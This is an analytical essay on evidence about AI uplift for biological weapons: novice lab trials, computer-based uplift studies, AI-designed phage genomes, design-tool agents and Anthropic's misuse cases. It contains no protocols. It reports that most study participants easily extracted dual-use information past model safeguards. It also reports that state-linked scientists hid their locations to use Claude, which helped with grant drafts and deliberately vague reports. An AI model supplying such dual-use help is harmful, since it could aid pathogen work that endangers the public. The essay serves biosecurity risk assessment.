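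This is a good argument against the idea that a clever enough model could simply invent a virus that ends civilisation, but it is less reassuring about pandemics. Wilke doubts that a designed virus could do more damage than COVID-19, but COVID-19 killed millions of people. The claim that serious danger is decades away is also a forecast about a fast-changing field. Kaelber reports that about one in a thousand computer-designed proteins bound to a chosen target in 2022, and about half did by 2025. Someone who once had to test a thousand designs to find a good one might now need to test two. Binding to a target is much simpler than being a working virus, but the change shows that AI can reduce laboratory work as well as reading.

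Public-health writers tend to be more moderate. *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), which Portside reprinted from the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina's newsletter, says that AI speeds up research that used to take years of training, but that physical laboratory work will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Jetelina leaves open how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is skill, equipment and the time needed to repeat experiments.

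Kaelber looks for a position between what he calls "AI doomer" fears and the dismissiveness of some biologists, including Wilke. He thinks AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks and could help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but that they can't invent wholly new ones. He concludes that the best defence is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. Wilke sees less danger but agrees with much of this remedy, recommending disease surveillance, vaccines and cleaner indoor air.

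The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that the risks from AI may not be transformative but could still erode the barrier of tacit knowledge, especially as laboratories automate and standardise their work. In the long run, automation weakens the sceptical case because people do not need to learn a procedure that a machine performs reliably.

Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, object that hypothetical AI-enabled weapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses chemical weapons in Ukraine and the US government loses staff who understand such threats. That is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't show that the risk from AI is small. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, the Japanese version of a September 2026 article, reports that quite a few scientists think existing controls are adequate, although its own summary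 calls the countermeasures imperfect and says that preparations urgently need strengthening.

### SecureBio's reply

SecureBio responded to the sceptics in October 2026 with *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and co-authors. It argues that treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier makes it look higher than it is, because the term covers skills of very different difficulty. People can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure can take years. The essay accepts that this kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices.

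Jia and colleagues argue that the skills that matter for security are those a person needs to cause serious harm. They contend that the simplest form of misuse needs only basic skills, so inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an international competition in engineering biology each year.

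These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of them learn it with teachers, working equipment and no need to hide, and they are not making weapons. The reply therefore depends on the claim that basic skills are enough. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, because testing it publicly would amount to publishing instructions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases don't refute it either, since they concern programmes with much more ambitious goals than the simplest possible weapon.

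Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, share SecureBio's concern that faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to make a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult practical work, but it only partly answers Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who stresses that living organisms are much less predictable than chemicals.

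### What each side should expect to see

A few more years without an attack would not settle the dispute. If Righetti's estimates of the yearly risk are right, the chance of a decade with no epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group is 98.5 per cent without AI coaching and 90 per cent with it. Both sides should therefore expect no such epidemic in the next decade, and other evidence would be more useful for deciding between them.

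| Observation | If skill and organisation are the main barriers | If missing expertise is the main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners who use AI in a laboratory | Better plans, but little more success in practical work | Clearly more success, increasing with each generation of models |
| Legitimate teams copying an unfamiliar method | Still need long visits from people who have done it | Increasingly manage with AI advice alone |
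| Failed plots that police uncover | Plotters had good advice but could not carry it out | Plotters get further than similar groups did before AI |
| People who attempt misuse | Mostly trained scientists and states | More people with little training |

Researchers have begun trials with beginners, but ordinary science offers far more cases than any trial could. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes that the US National Academies or the National Institutes of Health work with scientists who use AI in their experiments, and record the problems they meet and how they solve them. Collecting this evidence would not require any work on weapons. If laboratories that once needed a visiting expert for months began to need one for only a few days, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics.

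## Whether AI advice improves a beginner's work in the laboratory

The first studies to compare people with and without an LLM tested written plans. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, asked teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, meaning that chance could easily explain the gap. OpenAI ran a similar written test that year with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. With access to GPT-4, average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

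Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models were much weaker than today's. RAND's participants also used public versions that sometimes refused to answer. Neither study could show whether a beginner with a better plan could carry it out, which is what sceptics and worriers disagree about. Answering that requires testing beginners in a laboratory.

### A trial with 153 beginners

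The research non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Luca Righetti, who built the epidemic model described earlier, was one of the two senior authors. The advisory board included Kathleen Vogel, whose research on Soviet weapons plants supports the sceptical case.

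Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. A statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read online forums but not post on them. The 77 people in the second group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so those classifiers cannot explain the result.

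Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told participants what result to produce but not how to produce it. Participants chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not completing the work.

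Three of the five tasks formed a "core" series that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself, and Active Site says it is generally simpler to make than influenza.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
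| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers registered the last row as their main measure before the trial began. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 with LLMs, so access to the best models of mid-2025 made no detectable difference on that measure.

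### What four successes against five can rule out

Luck can easily change counts this small. One more success in the LLM group would have made the two rates almost identical, and two more would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues estimate that people with LLMs were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6 per cent, the interval ranges from LLMs cutting that rate to 1.6 per cent to LLMs raising it to 17 per cent.

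The trial is more informative about very large effects. The table below shows how often 77 people would produce four or fewer successes by chance, for different true success rates with an LLM.

| True success rate with an LLM | Expected successes among 77 | Chance of four or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 | 66% |
| 8% | 6.2 | 25% |
| 12% | 9.2 | 4% |
| 20% | 15.4 | 0.02% |
| 27% | 20.8 | less than one in a million |

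The bottom row shows the rate that a panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) had expected for the LLM group. The panel had expected 12 per cent for the internet group. The researchers had planned for an even larger gap, 40.4 per cent against 18.8. The trial rules out an effect of that size for these models, tasks and users.

The trial does not rule out that LLMs doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting such an effect, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. The table suggests that a true rate of 12 per cent was somewhat unlikely to produce only four successes. But the internet group's rate is just as uncertain. If the true rates were 4 per cent for the internet group and 8 per cent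 for the LLM group, the LLM group would have had four or fewer successes about a quarter of the time.

The difference in percentage points matters more than the ratio for estimating risk. A rough 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from nine points worse with an LLM to six points better. In the epidemic model, Righetti assumes that AI coaching would raise the share of science graduates able to make a virus by ten points, from 1 to 11 per cent. The mid-2025 models probably did not have an effect that large, even on a simpler task. This does not contradict the epidemic model, which describes a hypothetical future system, but it suggests that such a system did not yet exist in the summer of 2025.

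### Signs that the models helped a little

The other results mostly favoured the LLM group, which did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in keeping cells alive. If LLMs made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with LLMs succeeded at the cell task, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without, a statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because testing several tasks makes a chance finding more likely, and leaving out people who quit can make the two groups less alike than random assignment made them.

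LLM users also succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, more people in the LLM group than in the other group completed each of 21 steps. These 21 results are not independent, because one capable person who gets far through a task adds to the count at every step. Still, the pattern fits the idea that the models helped people get started and get further, even if they did not finish.

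Because so few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis after the trial that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that an LLM makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent chance that the effect is positive. An analysis chosen after a trial deserves less trust than one registered in advance, but together with the step-by-step results, this one makes a modest benefit more likely than none.

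The internet group's results also matter for the dispute over tacit knowledge. Keeping cells alive requires clean technique and a trained eye, which people usually learn from a colleague. The researchers had expected beginners to find it hard, yet 55 per cent managed it with no teacher and no AI. This supports Jia and colleagues' argument that people can learn basic manual skills quickly. But more than 80 per cent of people in both groups failed at assembling DNA, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and no need to work in secret.

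Success was also concentrated in a few people. In the internet group, 18 per cent succeeded at assembling DNA and 12 per cent at producing the virus. Both tasks were completed by 6.6 per cent, compared with the 2 per cent or so expected if the successes were unrelated, because some beginners were more capable across tasks. The average beginner's result may therefore be a poor guide to how unusually able and persistent beginners would perform, and they are also the most likely to make progress towards a weapon.

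### The Los Alamos pilot and the British findings

In an earlier and much smaller test, the model did slightly better. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

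On the first attempt, three of the five ChatGPT users finished, compared with one of the five others. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein in samples from three ChatGPT users and two of the others, so the final difference was one person. Even the gap on the first attempt is weak evidence, because if ChatGPT had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

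Staff scientists also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and made any effect of the AI harder to see. Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim statistical significance and argue that such studies are more useful for showing how people use AI. While designing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to solve that problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

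The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. It tested this in a real laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks.

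The protocol finding includes a comparison with the internet, so it is evidence of uplift, but in planning. The wet-lab finding concerns the laboratory work itself, but measuring uplift there would require knowing how similar novices do without AI. The trial in Massachusetts showed that some do surprisingly well. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that AI performance in some areas is doubling every eight months, so a trial can be out of date by the time its results are published.

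### Much larger gains on a computer

The strongest evidence that AI helps beginners comes from tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without LLMs on eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Novices could use several models, check one against another and spend up to 13 hours on the most complex tasks.

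Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also outscored experts using only the internet on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores were available. Asked about safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models.

Despite the large multiplier, novices scored low even with AI. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts their average accuracy at about 5 per cent without LLMs and 17 per cent with them. Novices with AI therefore got about five questions in six wrong, though some of the tests use the strict scoring described earlier, under which experts also score low. The ratio of these rounded averages is 3.4, not 4.16, so the exact multiplier probably depends on how the scores are averaged across people and questions.

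The samples were also small. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between working with and without LLMs. They supplied hundreds of answers, so one unusually good or poor user would affect about a tenth of them. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each. Some participants had experience testing language models, which may partly explain why so few had trouble with the safeguards.

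The comparison with experts probably made the novices look better than they were, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues. None of these problems is likely to fully explain a fourfold gain. Even the low end of the interval is more than a twofold gain, and an improvement is consistent with the high scores that models achieve on their own.

Companies' smaller tests of written plans have had less consistent results. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic found Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 notably improved novices' plans for acquiring a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. Earlier studies of this kind often had only eight to ten participants. In Reflection's trial, described earlier, most participants scored zero even though they had a much stronger model.

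### Why the two kinds of result differ

A novice can copy a correct answer onto a written test, but in a laboratory they have to carry it out, notice whether it worked and describe any failure well enough to get useful advice. Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs working alone often outscored novices using them. If people don't make full use of a model's ability when they only have to write down an answer, they will probably use even less of it when they also have to handle cells.

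In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives another reason why a good test score may not mean that a model can help in the laboratory. Batalis notes that a model might spot errors inserted into a published protocol but be unable to help a user whose experiment has failed. The two abilities may overlap, but a test of error-spotting does not directly measure troubleshooting.

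Practical work also requires many correct steps in a row. An adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time will give 20 correct answers in a row only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, the figure rises to 82 per cent. These figures overstate the difficulty of real work, because a user who notices an error can go back and fix it, but a beginner often won't notice. Because errors compound over many steps, a modest improvement in reliability that barely changes a test score could greatly increase the number of people who finish.

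Part of the gap between the written and laboratory results comes from how well the internet users did in each. They got about 5 per cent of the written answers right, which left room for a twentyfold improvement. In the laboratory trial, 55 per cent of the internet group kept their cells alive, so even perfect help could have raised that rate at most 1.8-fold. This difference explains little about the core sequence, where the internet group also rarely succeeded and the LLM group did no better.

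Beginners also had good alternatives to an LLM. Both the group with LLMs and the group without them rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video shows what correct technique looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

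Some of the LLM users may have used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded an image, even though a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Hong and colleagues found no significant sign that heavier users did better in the cell task, which they probably would have if poor use were the whole explanation. However, some participants may have asked more questions because they were struggling, which would hide a real benefit.

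*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and notes that a model can be more capable when software built around it lets it plan and use other tools. Participants in these trials mostly used ordinary chatbots, so the results may understate what a beginner could do with a well-designed AI laboratory assistant.

### What went wrong in the transcripts

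The results above leave open whether beginners failed because they lacked practical skill or because the models gave them bad advice. To find out, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the Massachusetts trial in November 2026 and examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

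They looked closely at the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. This step needs no manual skill, and it looked easy in the original analysis because 56 of the 60 LLM users who requested any materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the hands-on work.

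But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The remaining 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 per cent.

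This seriously challenges the view that the trial confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge. About half of the participants who got as far as requesting materials had a plan that would have failed even if a skilled technician had carried it out. Choosing the pieces is done on a computer, and the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice about it. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials, but the new analysis shows how much of the failure this could explain.

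A rough calculation suggests that better advice might have raised the LLM group's success rate to 32 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in the internet group. This assumes that all 60 people had followed a workable approach and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, which would be about 25 of the 77 people in the LLM group. But the people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able at the bench. If the other 31 had succeeded only half as often, the total would have been about 18 people, or 23 per cent, and a trial of this size could easily have failed to detect the difference from the internet group.

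Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. The second improvement may matter more for beginners, who are most likely to write such prompts. Another RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that recent gains on biology tests are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks. Both findings suggest that a trial today would show more uplift than the one in 2025.

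Better advice from newer models does not show that beginners would do better in the laboratory. Testing new models on the mistakes of old ones shows whether they still make them, but a person who gets past those points will face later problems on which nobody has compared the models. Users must also follow the advice and do the physical work. Even on the most generous reading of the notebooks, 59 per cent of the people with a workable approach to assembling DNA did not succeed, and 82 per cent of LLM users failed at the separate task of producing the virus.

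One would also need to know how often the internet group chose wrongly. About 14 of its members completed the DNA task, two more than in the LLM group. If the internet group made fewer wrong choices, the models' advice may have misled people in 2025, and correcting its errors would produce a clear gain. If both groups made just as many, part of the problem was that the choice is hard for any beginner.

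### What the trials leave out

All these studies simplify the path to a weapon. Participants in the Massachusetts trial received a working laboratory and materials, and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that any successful participant could have set up a laboratory or completed a full project alone. A person trying to make a weapon would also have to work in secret and with more dangerous organisms, conditions that the trials cannot ethically reproduce.

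Other features of the trial made the work harder than it might be for a real attacker. Participants had at most 156 hours, could not study the tasks between sessions and could not ask anyone for help. A determined person could spend years on the work, become much better at using AI and hire someone for the difficult parts. These limits applied to both groups, so they probably lowered both success rates, but their effect on the uplift from AI is harder to predict. With more practice, AI users might pull ahead or internet users might catch up.

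Righetti has written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, about what such trials can contribute. The trial's result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, and it provided a baseline for what beginners can do without AI, which specialists had disagreed about. Righetti cautions that a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, so it may underestimate what people will achieve once they learn to use the same model well. The trial also covered only one route to harm, a novice attempting laboratory work.

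### The missing repeat

Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the trial, and Righetti would like to see one every six months. As of early December 2026, no repeat with 2026 models appears to have come out. The best direct measurement of how much AI helps beginners in the laboratory is therefore more than a year old, and the models it tested are now several generations behind.

Some newer tests have no human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which an outside company, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. This kind of test will become more relevant as laboratories automate, but it measures the model's absolute capability in a simulation, and a beginner doing the work by hand may get much less out of the same model.

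Finding people who can repeat the 2025 trial is a bigger problem than paying for it. The trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during that time. It cost $1.9 million, which Righetti compares with an estimated $2.9 million for a leading biology benchmark.

If the internet group again succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time and LLMs added 15 percentage points, a repeat of the same size would very probably detect the difference. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the trial would need roughly 250 people in each group. Researchers could learn more from a smaller trial by measuring an outcome that more beginners reach, such as the cell task or the number of steps completed, although these are less direct signs that someone could make a virus.

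## Whether AI helps trained scientists and states more than beginners

The laboratory trials tested beginners, but some people who study biological risks expect AI to give dangerous help first to those who already have skills and a laboratory. A trained biologist can act on good advice right away. By the time a model can guide a beginner through a difficult project, earlier and weaker models have probably helped people who had some of the necessary skills. If that is right, trials with beginners will reveal the danger too late.

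According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners do. Experts in a neighbouring field may use it to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the relevant field mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Sundaram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, says that the benefit depends partly on "absorptive capacity", or how well people can take in and use new knowledge.

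The usual reply is that trained people are few, their colleagues and employers watch them, and the best of them don't need AI. In Righetti's epidemic model, most of the people whom AI makes capable are science graduates, not biologists with doctorates. But that result depends on the assumption that AI raises the graduates' success rate by ten percentage points. If the gain were only 0.15 points, the two groups would add equal numbers of capable people. A trial with 153 participants would be far too small to detect that gain.

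Supervision is also an imperfect protection. If the FBI identified the right man, supervision did not stop a scientist from mailing the anthrax letters of 2001. AI does not add to the danger from an expert who doesn't need it, but few people are expert at every stage of the work, and help with a single weak stage can matter a great deal.

Suppose a skilled group has a 50 per cent chance at each of three stages and a 2 per cent chance at a fourth. Its overall chance is 0.25 per cent. If AI raises the weak stage to 20 per cent, the overall chance becomes 2.5 per cent. A beginner with a 2 per cent chance at all four stages who gets the same help at one of them also improves tenfold, but only from about one in six million to one in 600,000. (These numbers are invented.)

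### What biological design tools do

Some biological design tools make predictions. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape a protein folds into from the sequence of its building blocks. With other tools, a researcher can specify a shape or function and get sequences that might have it. Genomic language models can write long new sequences of DNA and estimate how a mutation will affect an organism. One of them, Evo 2, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA.

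AI-designed sequences can differ greatly from anything in nature. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes AI-designed enzymes that worked about as well as natural ones, although some shared only 31 per cent of their sequence with them. But novelty alone does not make a sequence dangerous. Designing a working protein, writing a whole genome, building a living organism from it and making that organism hazardous are separate achievements.

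These tools are most useful to people who can test the resulting designs. Kaelber describes a biotechnology company that used AI to redesign the coat of a harmless virus so the virus could carry treatments into a hard-to-reach organ. The work took months. He thinks states, companies and even some university laboratories could manage a project of that size, and that manufacturing and animal testing were probably the most expensive parts.

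The software is rarely hard to get. A survey cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. It examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5 per cent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

### The National Academies' judgement on three tasks

The most cited assessment of these tools is *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025), a US National Academies report commissioned by the Department of Defense. It concludes that AI helps researchers most in thinking up and designing experiments, and that it does not necessarily make the designs easier to produce physically.

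| Task | What the committee thought AI tools could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Designing biomolecules, such as toxins | Existing tools could already do this | Harm would probably stay local |
| Making known pathogens more harmful | Tools might model a few specific features | Too little data, and many interacting causes |
| Designing a virus from nothing | No existing tool could do this | No known data suitable for training one |

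Sundaram summarises the second judgement as meaning that modifying pathogens was beyond the tools of the time. The committee's own wording is more guarded and does not rule out partial help, which might be all that a state or a skilled team needs.

The committee treated data as the best early sign of danger. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials decide in advance what new data or abilities should prompt a fresh assessment. For example, if someone published good data linking viruses' genetic sequences to disease severity, evaluators would check whether AI models could now predict severity.

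Righetti and colleagues give figures that help explain this focus. They estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public database of protein structures used to train it cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. Without comparable data, cheaper computing and better programming may achieve little.

### Viruses with genomes written by AI

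The third judgement soon needed qualifying. In August 2026 the journal *Science* published a study in which researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research non-profit, used two genomic language models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), they chose nearly 300 designs from thousands of candidates and assembled 285, of which 16 produced working viruses. Some of these killed bacteria better than a natural relative, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that had become resistant to that relative.

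Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* reports that the researchers want to treat infections that no longer respond to drugs, and that they deliberately used models whose training data excluded viruses that infect people. In a commentary in the same journal, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University warn that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI "now exists" but the governance to steer it safely does not, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. They think nobody should use such methods to generate viruses that infect humans, animals or plants.

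Whether this counts as designing a virus from nothing is debatable, because the researchers used a well-known bacteriophage as a template. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a pseudonymous blogger with academic training in the subject, compares the result to an LLM that has studied many copies of one famous poem and, given its opening lines, writes something very similar. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the sixteen viruses as substantially novel, but also cites a study that found Evo 2's working genomes lie close to known ones. Both can be true, because a genome can differ from its relatives in many places and still resemble them more than anything else. Despite doubting the novelty, eukaryote wants researchers to stop this work.

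The study shows that AI can write a complete, working genome for a very simple virus when it has many closely related examples. It is much weaker evidence that AI could do the same for viruses that infect people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that, as of September 2026, no published study had used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed in the laboratory that it worked.

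Testing explains much of the difference in what experts and beginners gain from AI. At a success rate of 16 in 285, a team would need to test about 52 designs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works. At a hundredth of that rate, it would need to test about 5,300. Bacteriophages are quick and safe to test, but work on a human pathogen needs protective facilities, and no laboratory experiment can fully show how a virus would spread through a population. AI design therefore favours organisations that can run many experiments. This supports both the claim that experts gain first and the sceptics' view that a good design is far from a weapon.

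### Agents that operate the specialised tools

An LLM agent that runs biological design tools for a user can choose a tool, inspect its output and pass it to the next one. Righetti and colleagues note that such agents have already designed proteins that worked in laboratory tests.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives further examples. Junior researchers used an LLM-based system to plan gene-editing experiments, which they carried out successfully. On one set of tests, every LLM agent outscored the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at writing instructions for laboratory robots. A real robot following instructions from one of the models, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, then assembled DNA correctly in three experiments.

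An agent of this kind makes both beginners and experts more capable, but how much it helps depends on what the user can do with the output. A beginner may get a list of designs without being able to judge or build any of them. A laboratory biologist who cannot program gains a whole class of tools and can already test the results. A specialist in computational design could already do the work and mainly gains speed. The biologist may gain the most, but does not fit the usual division between novices and world-leading experts.

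Agents could also help people build new design tools. Righetti and colleagues point out that three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took only four months to build Boltz-1, which matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3. If a shortage of programmers is holding back more dangerous tools, agents could quickly make up for that shortage. They will help much less if the shortage is of data, as the National Academies committee believed, though they might collect results scattered across published papers.

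### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides evidence about what trained scientists ask of AI, and describes the five cases mentioned earlier in detail. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

| Research | Setting | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing an insect-borne virus | Planned for a military research institute | Filters blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
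| Adapting an animal virus to mammals | A credible research institution | Weaker models gave weeks of help with planning, analysis and writing |
| Studying how certain viruses evade immune defences | A state-associated disease laboratory | Drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
| Cataloguing and redesigning venom toxins, with new medicines as the stated aim | A state-supported programme | Helped build the catalogue and the design software |
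| Redesigning other toxins on a computer | A national research programme | Helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports |

Anthropic could see conversations, account details and some documents. From these it inferred that the group working on the animal virus probably had physical samples, and that the project on the insect-borne virus had gone beyond a funding proposal. It could not tell what anyone meant to do with the results. It describes the people involved as working scientists and says it does not "assert that they intended harm".

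Anthropic also suggests that scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons organisation, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. The comparison is historically sound, but it could be made about almost any innocent-looking project in a country Anthropic distrusts, so it is not evidence that these five were part of a weapons programme.

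Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who saw the findings before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Weber's description goes further than the published evidence, because Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

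Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who is more cautious. Koblentz points out that all the pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and that the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. He thinks nobody can tell from these cases whether the work was connected to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know about the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, and any other evidence that the country has such a programme. Outsiders cannot check most of this while the names remain secret.

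The people in all five cases hid their locations, but this is weak evidence of bad intent because Anthropic does not serve their regions. Any scientist there has to hide their location to use Claude, whether for vaccines or for weapons. Another expert told Gounder that the people could be legitimate researchers who want the same help as their American and European colleagues. The request for vague progress reports is more suspicious, although ordinary secrecy rules could explain it.

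The cases are also a poor guide to how common such work is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases do show that trained scientists value these models enough to go to some trouble to get access to them, but how much the models improved their research is unknown. A model may save weeks of writing on a grant application, but writing is seldom the hardest part of working with a dangerous virus. Anthropic judged the uplift in the animal-virus case to be limited, because its filters had confined the researcher to weaker models.

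### Why no trial has tested experts in a laboratory

No public trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists in a wet lab. At Los Alamos, a national laboratory which employs many scientists, Romero-Severson and colleagues still recruited staff without wet-lab experience. Zhang and colleagues included experts in their computer-based study, but only as a comparison group without LLMs, so they couldn't measure how much LLMs would have helped the experts.

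Experts are harder to test than beginners. Beginners have similar skills, so random assignment tends to produce comparable groups. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in the field may both be experts but will work at very different speeds. Ordinary tasks are also too easy to show much improvement among experts. If 95 per cent of them succeed without AI, the success rate can rise by at most five percentage points. A task difficult enough to challenge them might produce knowledge too dangerous to publish.

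One solution is to compare each expert with themselves by giving them two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, in random order. The main measure would be time or the number of failed attempts, since most experts would finish eventually.

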